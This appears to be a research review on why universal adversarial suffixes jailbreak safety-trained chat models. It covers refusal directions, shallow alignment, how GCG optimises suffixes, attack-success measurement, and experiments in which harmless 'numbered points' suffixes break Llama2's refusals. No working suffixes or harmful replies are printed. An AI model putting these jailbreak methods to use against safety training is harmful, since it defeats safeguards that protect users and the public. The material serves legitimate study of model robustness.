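# Adversarial suffixes as dominant features that drive universal jailbreaks

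## Background: chat models, refusals and optimised suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a harmful request to make a chat model answer instead of refusing. The string is usually gibberish. Most of the suffixes that researchers have studied come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method introduced in 2023. Its inventors noticed that a single string could work on many requests that were not used in the search. One proposed explanation is that the string carries a feature, meaning a pattern the model has learned to use, that is strong enough to outweigh the request in determining the model's response. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing how a chat model processes a prompt, what happens inside it when it refuses, and how researchers decide that an attack has worked.

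### From prompt to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Before the model receives a user's message, the software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins.

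Suppose a user asks "How do I break into a house?" and adds an adversarial suffix, a run of apparent nonsense. After any opening formatting, the model's input consists of the request, the suffix, and the tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. From here on, "chat template tokens" means only these tokens between the user's message and the reply. The reply starts with something like "I cannot help with that" if the model refuses, or "Sure, here is how to break into a house" if the attack is working. The chat template tokens are the same in every conversation and have no content of their own, but the model computes the first word of its reply from its internal state at the last of them. Information from the request and the suffix must therefore reach that position to affect the first word.

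It gets there through the residual stream and attention. Each token has its own running vector of numbers, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model has learned for that vocabulary item) and to which every layer adds something. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another by reading from it and writing to it. Attention heads, the components that connect one token with another, read from the stream of one token and write to the stream of another. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the whole update for the token at position $j$ in layer $\ell$ in a form that comes, leaving out some normalisation, to

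$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \sum_{i \le j}\sum_h A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W^{(\ell,h)}$$

The MLP term is a small network that processes each position separately. The double sum is attention, the only part that brings in information from other positions. For every head $h$, each earlier token $i$ contributes its own vector, transformed by a learned matrix $W$ and scaled by a weight $A$ between 0 and 1. The attention output at the last template token is therefore a sum, with some terms from the request and some from the suffix. The weights within a head add up to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request.

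### What happens when a model refuses

Chat models learn to refuse through safety training. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes the usual aim of this training as a model that is helpful and harmless and refuses harmful queries. Developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce replies that people rate highly.

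Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at each layer and each template token. Subtracting the average harmless vector from the average harmful one gave a candidate direction for every layer and position. They kept the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal and called it the refusal direction. To erase it, they removed the component of the residual stream along that direction at every layer and token, replacing each vector $x$ with $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly every harmful request then mostly complied. Adding the direction on harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits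 of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results held in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

The same team then tested how an adversarial suffix affects this direction. They ran a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with a suffix that works, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token, activation along the refusal direction was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with the random string, but with the working suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The team pointed out that this was only one suffix on one small model, but wider data also support the link. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared properties of suffixes that might predict whether they carry over to new cases, and found that the strongest predictor was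 how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction.

The idea that a single direction controls refusal has turned out to be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that cones of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction they found represented refusal or something like "danger". The discussion below relies only on the fact that the direction's presence correlates with refusal.

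The 2024 work took its measurements at the template tokens, which seem to be a good place for them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Harmful and harmless content separated much more clearly in the model's internal state at these tokens than at the last token of the generated text.

Safety training also mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.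 A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed only how its replies begin, and this is roughly what they found. Along harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models differed from those of their base models most over the opening tokens and much less after that. Starting a safety-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful continuation from near zero to over 50%.

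They attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings that the reward could penalise. Training need not stay this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard one, and continues to suppress them between the 20th and 100th token of the reply. But most of the research on suffixes concerns models with ordinary safety training, and for those an attacker who controls the first few words of the reply has done most of what a jailbreak requires.

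### The search for a suffix

GCG goes straight for those first words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the body of the answer open when they attacked harmful requests. They looked for the suffix that makes an affirmative opening as probable as possible. With $r$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix, $c$ for the chat template tokens and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of an opening such as "Sure, here is how to break into a house", the objective is

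$$\max_{s}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p\,(y_t \mid r, s, c, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The target opening repeats the request because the search could otherwise find a suffix that gets the model to say "Sure" to a different, harmless request. If the suffix amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke", for example, the model would say "Sure" and tell a joke, leaving the original request unanswered.

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot improve a suffix through small continuous changes. GCG instead uses the model's gradients to estimate how each possible token swap would change the objective, and shortlists replacements for every position in the suffix. It then tests a sample of these swaps by running the model, keeps the best, and repeats. To optimise one suffix for several requests, it sums the objective over all of them.

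The result of such a search is a token suffix, which consists of real vocabulary items that anyone can type. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead optimise the vectors at the suffix positions directly. The resulting embedding suffix need not correspond to any text. It is easier to find because vectors can change by small steps, but users can't enter it in a chat window, and its vectors are meaningful only for a model with the same embedding space. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024), whose experiments are central to the features explanation, uses embedding suffixes and fits them to whole sets of prompts at once. Success with an embedding suffix shows that the model responds to some input in that way, but not that a user could supply that input.

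### Universality and transfer between models

Zou and colleagues reported two kinds of generalisation, which researchers often conflate. Universality is the share of different harmful requests on which one suffix succeeds against a single model. Transfer between models is a suffix's success on a model that was not used to find it.

The evidence for universality came from tuning one suffix on 25 requests and testing it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of these with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When GCG tuned a separate suffix for each request, only 56% of the suffixes worked on their own request with Llama-2. The two tests used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that tuning a suffix to work on many requests makes it less effective on each one.

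To test transfer, they tuned a suffix on four open models together and tried it on commercial models with 388 requests. It worked on 47.4% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4, 37.6% with Claude 1 and 1.8% with Claude 2. These models are now outdated, and GCG works less well on some newer ones. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it directly on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests.

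Universality and transfer to other models can each occur without the other. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), plain GCG suffixes tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 43.7% of test requests on that model, 79.0% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 5.8% on Gemma-7B-It. A theory of universality, which explains why one suffix works on many requests, may or may not also explain transfer.

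### What counts as a success

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a judge. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Later studies use trained classifiers or a second language model with written criteria. The choice of judge can change the ASR considerably. Tan and colleagues scored GCG attacks on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and got 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge.

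Part of the gap consists of replies that neither refuse nor help. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but gives a useless answer. Their StrongREJECT classifier grades replies from 0 to 1. Ben-Tov and colleagues, whose measurements provide much of the evidence on universality, count an attack as successful if it scores at least 0.65.

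Better judges still disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight of them the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from each of two Llama models, and one of the team labelled all the responses by hand. Two of the eight disagreed with each other about which model was the weaker, while the human labels showed little difference:

| Judge | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
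| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many fake-news answers from Llama-3, and OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The gap between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when OpenAI Moderation was the judge. False positives, such as flagged refusals, raise the ASR and are common where replies are ambiguous. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on 330 replies that contained no outright refusals. About a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

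Large differences between attacks persist across judges. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges scored erasing the refusal direction 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG.

The ASR also depends on the choice of requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, Tan and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3.2-1B succeeded on 39.9% of requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues built, and on 63.4% of a set of coding requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which requires the same idea of success, the same kind of request and the same attack conditions. For example, GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat is 84% in Zou and colleagues' test, 43.7% in Xiao and colleagues' and 4.2% by Wan and colleagues' human labels. No judge gave Wan and colleagues' set of responses an ASR above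 7.7%, so differences in judging cannot explain most of that spread. It presumably comes mostly from differences in the requests and in how each team ran the search. Comparisons between suffixes are more reliable within a single study that uses one judge and one set of requests.

### The puzzle

When GCG runs on a single request, its objective includes only that request and a target opening that repeats it, so it doesn't reward a suffix for working on other requests. Yet when Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned each suffix on one request and tried it on 741, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the set, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. For example, quite a few suffixes fitted to a question about breaking into houses also work on a request for a fake news story.

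## The hypothesis that adversarial inputs are features, from image classifiers to language models

Researchers found adversarial inputs for image classifiers years before anyone attacked chat models with suffixes. An attacker can change a photo of a dog so slightly that no person notices, and a classifier that recognised the original will label the new version a cat. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Perturbations computed for one classifier often fool others, and some single perturbations fool a classifier when added to most images. Many researchers saw these errors as a malfunction caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The idea that suffixes carry features descends from a 2019 paper that disputed this view.

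### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to patterns that predict the right answer. Since training rewards only accuracy, a faint texture that tends to occur in photos of cats is as good a clue as ears or a tail, even if no person can see it.

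Their definitions use the simplest case, with two classes and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the most damaging change open to an attacker, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

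$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, usually all those below some small size. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training does not penalize the use of such features, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label.

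To show that real classifiers use non-robust features, the team chose a target class for each image in a training set. They added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier assign the image to the target class, then relabelled the image to match. A picture that any person would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

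They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of an image is no guide to its label. With a fixed rule, under which every dog becomes a cat, for example, the visible content is a perfect guide to the wrong label, and a classifier that relied on it would fail on normal images. Accuracy on normal test images was well above chance in both cases:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
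| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%.

The lower row is the better evidence. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and when the labels are random, a new classifier can learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that this explains at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed rule controls for this leakage because the robust features under that rule still strongly indicate the wrong class.

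The theory also explains why perturbations transfer between models. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained classifiers will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

### A perturbation that outweighs the image

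In that work each image had its own perturbation. A suffix that works on many requests is more like a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked whether the image or the perturbation contributes more to the classifier's output when the two are added together. They recorded the logits, the scores a classifier computes for every class before it picks the highest, for the image alone, for the perturbation alone and for the sum. They then measured how closely the logits for the sum correlated with those for each part.

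They first tried the measure on pairs of ordinary photos. In one pair, the logits for the blend had a correlation of 0.88 with those for a photo of a rabbit and 0.19 with those for the other photo, and the classifier classified the blend as a rabbit. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the classifier gave the blend the same class as one of its two photos. In 96% of those cases, the logits for that photo had the higher correlation with those for the blend.

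They then tested a universal perturbation designed to make a classifier label images as sea lions. When they added it to a photo, the resulting logits correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photo alone. They concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images behave like noise beside them. Universal perturbations with no particular target class also dominated, but less clearly. Perturbations designed for one image did not dominate. On their own they behaved like noise, and the image kept most of its influence on the logits, but the classifier still misclassified it. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that such a perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its own image.

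If images are just background noise, it should hardly matter which ones an attacker uses to find a universal perturbation. This was roughly true on GoogleNet, where perturbations fitted to ImageNet photos sent 59.9% of test images to the target class and those fitted to three other photo collections sent 58.9% to 60.0%. Perturbations fitted to plain white images or random noise worked less well, so comparing images to noise has limits.

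Perturbations that were dominant in one network usually weren't dominant in others. The sea lion perturbations changed the prediction to the target class for between 50% and 83% of images on the network used to find them. On other networks the figure was below 2%, except between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. A feature that explains universality may therefore explain little about transfer between models.

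Universal perturbations also complicate the hypothesis, because a new classifier learns less from them than from perturbations made for single images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The new classifier scored 74.5% on normal images when trained with single-image perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones. Accuracy fell as each perturbation was fitted to more images, from 57.4% with 8 images to 21.8% with 32. This is surprising because universal perturbations look more meaningful to people, showing shapes like birds and dogs' heads when magnified.

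"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. For Ilyas and colleagues, it is a pattern that predicts the label in real data. For Zhang and colleagues, it is a part of the input that has a consistent effect on the output, whatever the rest of the input contains. Universal perturbations are strong features in the second sense but rather weak ones in the first. The explanation of universal suffixes relies mostly on the second sense, so the 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports it less directly than its frequent citation might suggest.

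### Bugs, shortcuts and interference

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples with no useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that pushed one classifier towards the wrong class while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still chose the right one. The resulting images fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. The relabelling experiment also failed. With labels assigned by a fixed rule, a new classifier trained on these images scored 2.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images with ordinary perturbations.

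Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The classifier had to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost all test images after a perturbation about ninety times smaller. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

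Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features that fixing bugs will not eliminate the problem, not that all of them do. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new classifier learns nothing from them, as expected if transfer depends on shared features. Both kinds of adversarial example clearly exist, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the search. The same could be true of suffixes, so showing that one suffix carries a feature would not establish whether others do.

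Another objection is that non-robust features may be useful only for some training methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made sets of images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, as extracted from classifiers trained with labels. They then trained networks on these images with four methods. One used labels, and the other three had networks match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise, which require no labels. They scored each network by how well a simple classifier could use what it had learned, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with normal images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

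They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Their transfer results agree with this. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different training methods.

This is a good argument against treating non-robust features as fundamental properties of images. It weakens the explanation of suffixes less, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut as easily as a real feature. If safety training leaves a model with a crude rule about which prompts to refuse, a string that triggers an exception to that rule will work whether or not the rule reflects anything real.

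A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, as the refusal direction seems to be. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Let $h$ be the activation vector, $v_i$ the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $a_i$ the strength of that feature. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

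$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, chosen so that their contributions to the sum all have the same sign. The network then behaves as though feature $j$ were present even though $a_j$ is zero.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could control the overlaps. A standard search found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same directions as those they had calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no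 adversarial examples. Transfer depended on whether networks arranged their features alike. With uncorrelated training data, networks from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Strong correlations in the data made the arrangements nearly identical, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict how attacks on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 would affect classes other than the original and the target. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results when the ten classes passed through a layer with two dimensions, but only 0.16 when the layer had ten. The researchers say superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

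Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, and that a strong attack on ResNet18, an image classifier, activated 2.8 times as many features in a late layer as clean images did. But they could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. Their account is compatible with the relabelling experiment. They suggest that perturbations combine parts of many useful computations, which would give a new classifier something to learn from.

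A gibberish suffix that worked through interference instead could push a model away from refusing through many small, unrelated effects, without containing anything equivalent to "answer in numbered points". It might still work on many requests and influence the model more than they do, but there would be no particular reason to expect the replies to share a recognisable style.

### What carries over to language models

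The central conjecture of *Unleashing the Unseen*, taken from Ilyas and colleagues, is that adversarial suffixes may be features that can dominate a model's behaviour. The paper also applies a correlation test like Zhang and colleagues' to the model's internal states. The general idea applies to text as well as images, since a suffix can also have an effect that doesn't depend on the rest of the input, but several details of the image work don't carry over.

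The definition of a useful feature requires a correct answer $y$, but a chat model produces a whole reply rather than a class label. The nearest substitute is whether the model complies or refuses. A pattern would then be useful if it tends to go with compliance in the training data. Numbered points probably qualify, because helpful answers often use them and short refusals rarely do, but this is a guess about the data. The substitute is crude, since a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless.

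GCG also has no small perturbation budget equivalent to the set $\Delta(x)$, which determines the line between robust and non-robust features. It limits the length of the suffix but not how much the suffix may change the meaning of the prompt. In the image experiments, the budget was small enough to guarantee that a perturbed dog still looked like a dog, so the new classifier had to be learning from something people could not see. A suffix may carry a pattern that any reader would understand, so a harmless style is a candidate feature.

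The suffix is also visible, so a person or a filter can notice it even if its meaning is obscure. Because it is part of the text, it can change what the user is asking for. Experiments on suffixes therefore have to check that the model answered the original request.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues' test adds the perturbation to the image pixel by pixel, while a suffix follows the request and interacts with it through attention. Dominance is arguably a more natural idea in language models, because the request and the suffix compete for a fixed total of attention.

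Many suffixes that GCG tunes on one request also work on others. This is puzzling given the image results, where perturbations made for one image did not dominate. By analogy, a suffix tuned on one request should depend on that request. If the features explanation is right, GCG must sometimes find a dominant feature even when its objective doesn't require one, perhaps because that is an easy way to get an affirmative opening. The suffixes that work on the most requests should then dominate most.

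### Four predictions

If suffixes work by carrying dominant features, four predictions follow that experiments can test.

1. A suffix should have a consistent effect on harmless prompts. If it carries a style, then adding it to a question about healthy eating and to one about the capital of France should produce replies in that style. The share of harmless prompts on which this happens is the suffix's style induction rate. A low rate would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. *Unleashing the Unseen* allows that some features may produce no style that people recognise. Besides, if the feature is simply "start by agreeing", it will be invisible on harmless prompts, because the model agrees to those anyway.

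2. It should be possible to turn harmless features into attacks. A researcher could fit a suffix to harmless questions and answers that have only a format in common, then add it to harmful requests. If the model complies, the cause cannot be that the search optimised for harmful answers. The hypothesis doesn't require every format to work, only those strong enough to outweigh the request. But this makes it easy to explain away failures by calling the feature weak, so a fair test needs some measure of strength other than the attack's success.

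3. Measurements inside the model should show the suffix outweighing the request. The effect should be larger for suffixes that work than for random strings or failed suffixes, and it should grow with universality. Even a clear result would leave open what kind of thing the suffix is. A string that merely disrupts the model's processing could also drown out the request, and so could one that works through interference. Reducing the suffix's influence and checking whether refusals return would be stronger evidence than a correlation.

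4. Training a model on the feature alone should weaken its refusals. This is the nearest counterpart to the relabelling experiment. A researcher would fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless prompts and harmless replies that share the feature, with no suffix, and then test it on harmful requests. The comparison should be with fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary harmless data, in case any further training weakens refusals. Even so, the inference is less secure than in the image case. There, a new classifier gained an ability that it could only have got from the perturbations. Here, a model loses a behaviour, and it could do so for many reasons that have nothing to do with the feature.

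## Experiments that turn a harmless response style into a suffix

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that GCG suffixes sometimes made models answer point by point. In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, they tested whether harmless features can become attacks. They fitted suffixes to harmless questions and answers that shared a style, then added the suffixes to harmful requests. A suffix for numbered points made Llama2-7B, which normally refuses such requests, answer nearly all of them, but a suffix for verse had almost no effect.

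The published version, *Unleashing the Unseen*, appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The first version covered only embedding suffixes on three models. The published version keeps those figures and adds token suffixes and a fourth model, so all the results below come from it.

### Fitting one suffix to many answers

The method starts from a set of harmless prompts, each paired with a target reply in the chosen style. It looks for a single suffix that makes the model likely to give the paired reply to every prompt. With $q_i$ for the prompts, $t_i$ for the target replies, $s$ for the suffix and $c$ for the chat template tokens, the search minimises, up to scaling,

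$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\,(t_i \mid q_i, s, c)$$

The replies cover a thousand different topics, and a short suffix can't store all of them. It can only raise the probability of what they have in common, such as numbering if they are all lists. This is why the team calls the method a universal feature extractor, but the loss doesn't single out style. The target replies also all answer the question, so a suffix could make answering more likely too.

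Unlike in GCG, the prompts and targets are all harmless, and the model would have answered the prompts without a suffix. No refusals occur during the search, so if the finished suffix bypasses refusals, it does so as a side effect.

For an embedding suffix, the method adjusts the suffix vectors by gradient descent on this loss. For a token suffix, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}}$$

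where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{embed}}$ is the average distance from each suffix vector to the nearest embeddings in the model's vocabulary and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. At intervals, the method replaces each vector with the closest real token.

### Verse and numbered points

The team drew 1,000 harmless prompts at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies, and had Llama2-7B-Chat rewrite the replies in two styles. The replies in the Poem dataset are quatrains and couplets in a lyrical tone, while those in the Structure dataset are lists of numbered points, usually two to four. GPT-4 then filtered out harmful or low-quality pairs, but some odd ones remained. For example, the Structure answer to "What is the capital of France?" has three points, and the second explains that the capital is a city and not a country.

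They fitted suffixes for each style on each model and kept the best one. To measure the style induction rate, which they call "transferability", they added the suffix to 500 randomly chosen Alpaca prompts and had GPT-4-turbo check the replies for the style. They also checked by hand, and the resulting rates were always within three points of GPT-4-turbo's. To measure the ASR, they added the suffix to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4-turbo judged whether each attack succeeded, with instructions not to count vague or very short replies, and rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

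| Model and suffix type | Poem: style induction | Poem: ASR | Structure: style induction | Structure: ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B, token | 88.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama2-7B, embedding | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama3-8B, embedding | 85.4% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, token | 77.0% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B, embedding | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
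| Vicuna-7B, embedding | 95.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

The top row is the most informative. Both suffixes consist of real tokens and induce their styles equally well on harmless prompts, but the Structure suffix breaks Llama2's refusals on 67.8% of harmful requests and the Poem suffix on none. Llama2's ASR without a suffix was also zero, so the whole increase is due to the Structure suffix. The average harmfulness score with the Poem suffix was 1.00, which means that Llama2 was refusing, not writing poems too vague to count. The team did not report whether the refusals were in verse. If they were, verse would be a strong feature that doesn't compete with refusing.

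These results are good evidence that a suffix can become an attack without any harmful data in the search. They also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which any sufficiently strong feature overrides safety training. Poem and Structure are about equally strong on Llama2 when strength is measured by how well each suffix induces its style on harmless prompts, which doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds.

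The embedding suffixes gave higher ASRs than the token suffixes in every comparison, which is unsurprising because embedding attacks are powerful in general. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) fitted universal embedding attacks to half of a set of harmful requests and, by a cumulative measure of success, came close to 100% on the other half with every model tested. The 99.4% is surprising because harmless training pairs were enough to reach it. Llama3, the newest of the four models, has only an embedding result, so it remains unclear whether a Structure suffix that someone could type would work on it.

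The Poem suffixes also worked on Mistral and Vicuna, which the team describes as weakly aligned. This may be because a feature has to outweigh a model's safety training, and these models have less of it. But the team gives no ASR for either model without a suffix or with a random one, so some of the 66.8% for the Poem token suffix on Mistral may come from requests that Mistral would have answered anyway.

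Verse also seems to convey harmful content less effectively. On Vicuna, the ASRs of the Poem and Structure suffixes differ by less than seven points, but the average harmfulness score was 3.38 with Poem and 4.93 with Structure.

Each cell in the table comes from one suffix, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between searches. That variation could account for small differences between cells. It is unlikely to explain the gap between the styles on Llama2, because that gap appears with both types of suffix and again on Llama3.

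### The correlation test

To find out whether the suffix outweighs the request inside the model, the team used a test much like the one Zhang and colleagues had applied to images. They recorded the last hidden state, the final vector from which the model computes the probabilities for its next token. They did this for the request alone, for the suffix alone and for the two together. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the combined state and each of the other two. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with coordinates $u_k$ and $v_k$, this is

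$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)(v_k - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k - \bar v)^2}}$$

The team concludes that the suffix dominates if the combined state correlates more strongly with the suffix's state than with the request's. They first tried this measure on 100 harmful requests, using a meaningless suffix of 20 exclamation marks and GCG suffixes that were each tuned to a single request. They then applied it to the Poem and Structure embedding suffixes on Llama2-7B.

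| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG, tuned to each request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.78 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the suffix dominates with the two kinds that work, while the request dominates with the two suffixes that fail. The team says this explains why the Structure suffix succeeds.

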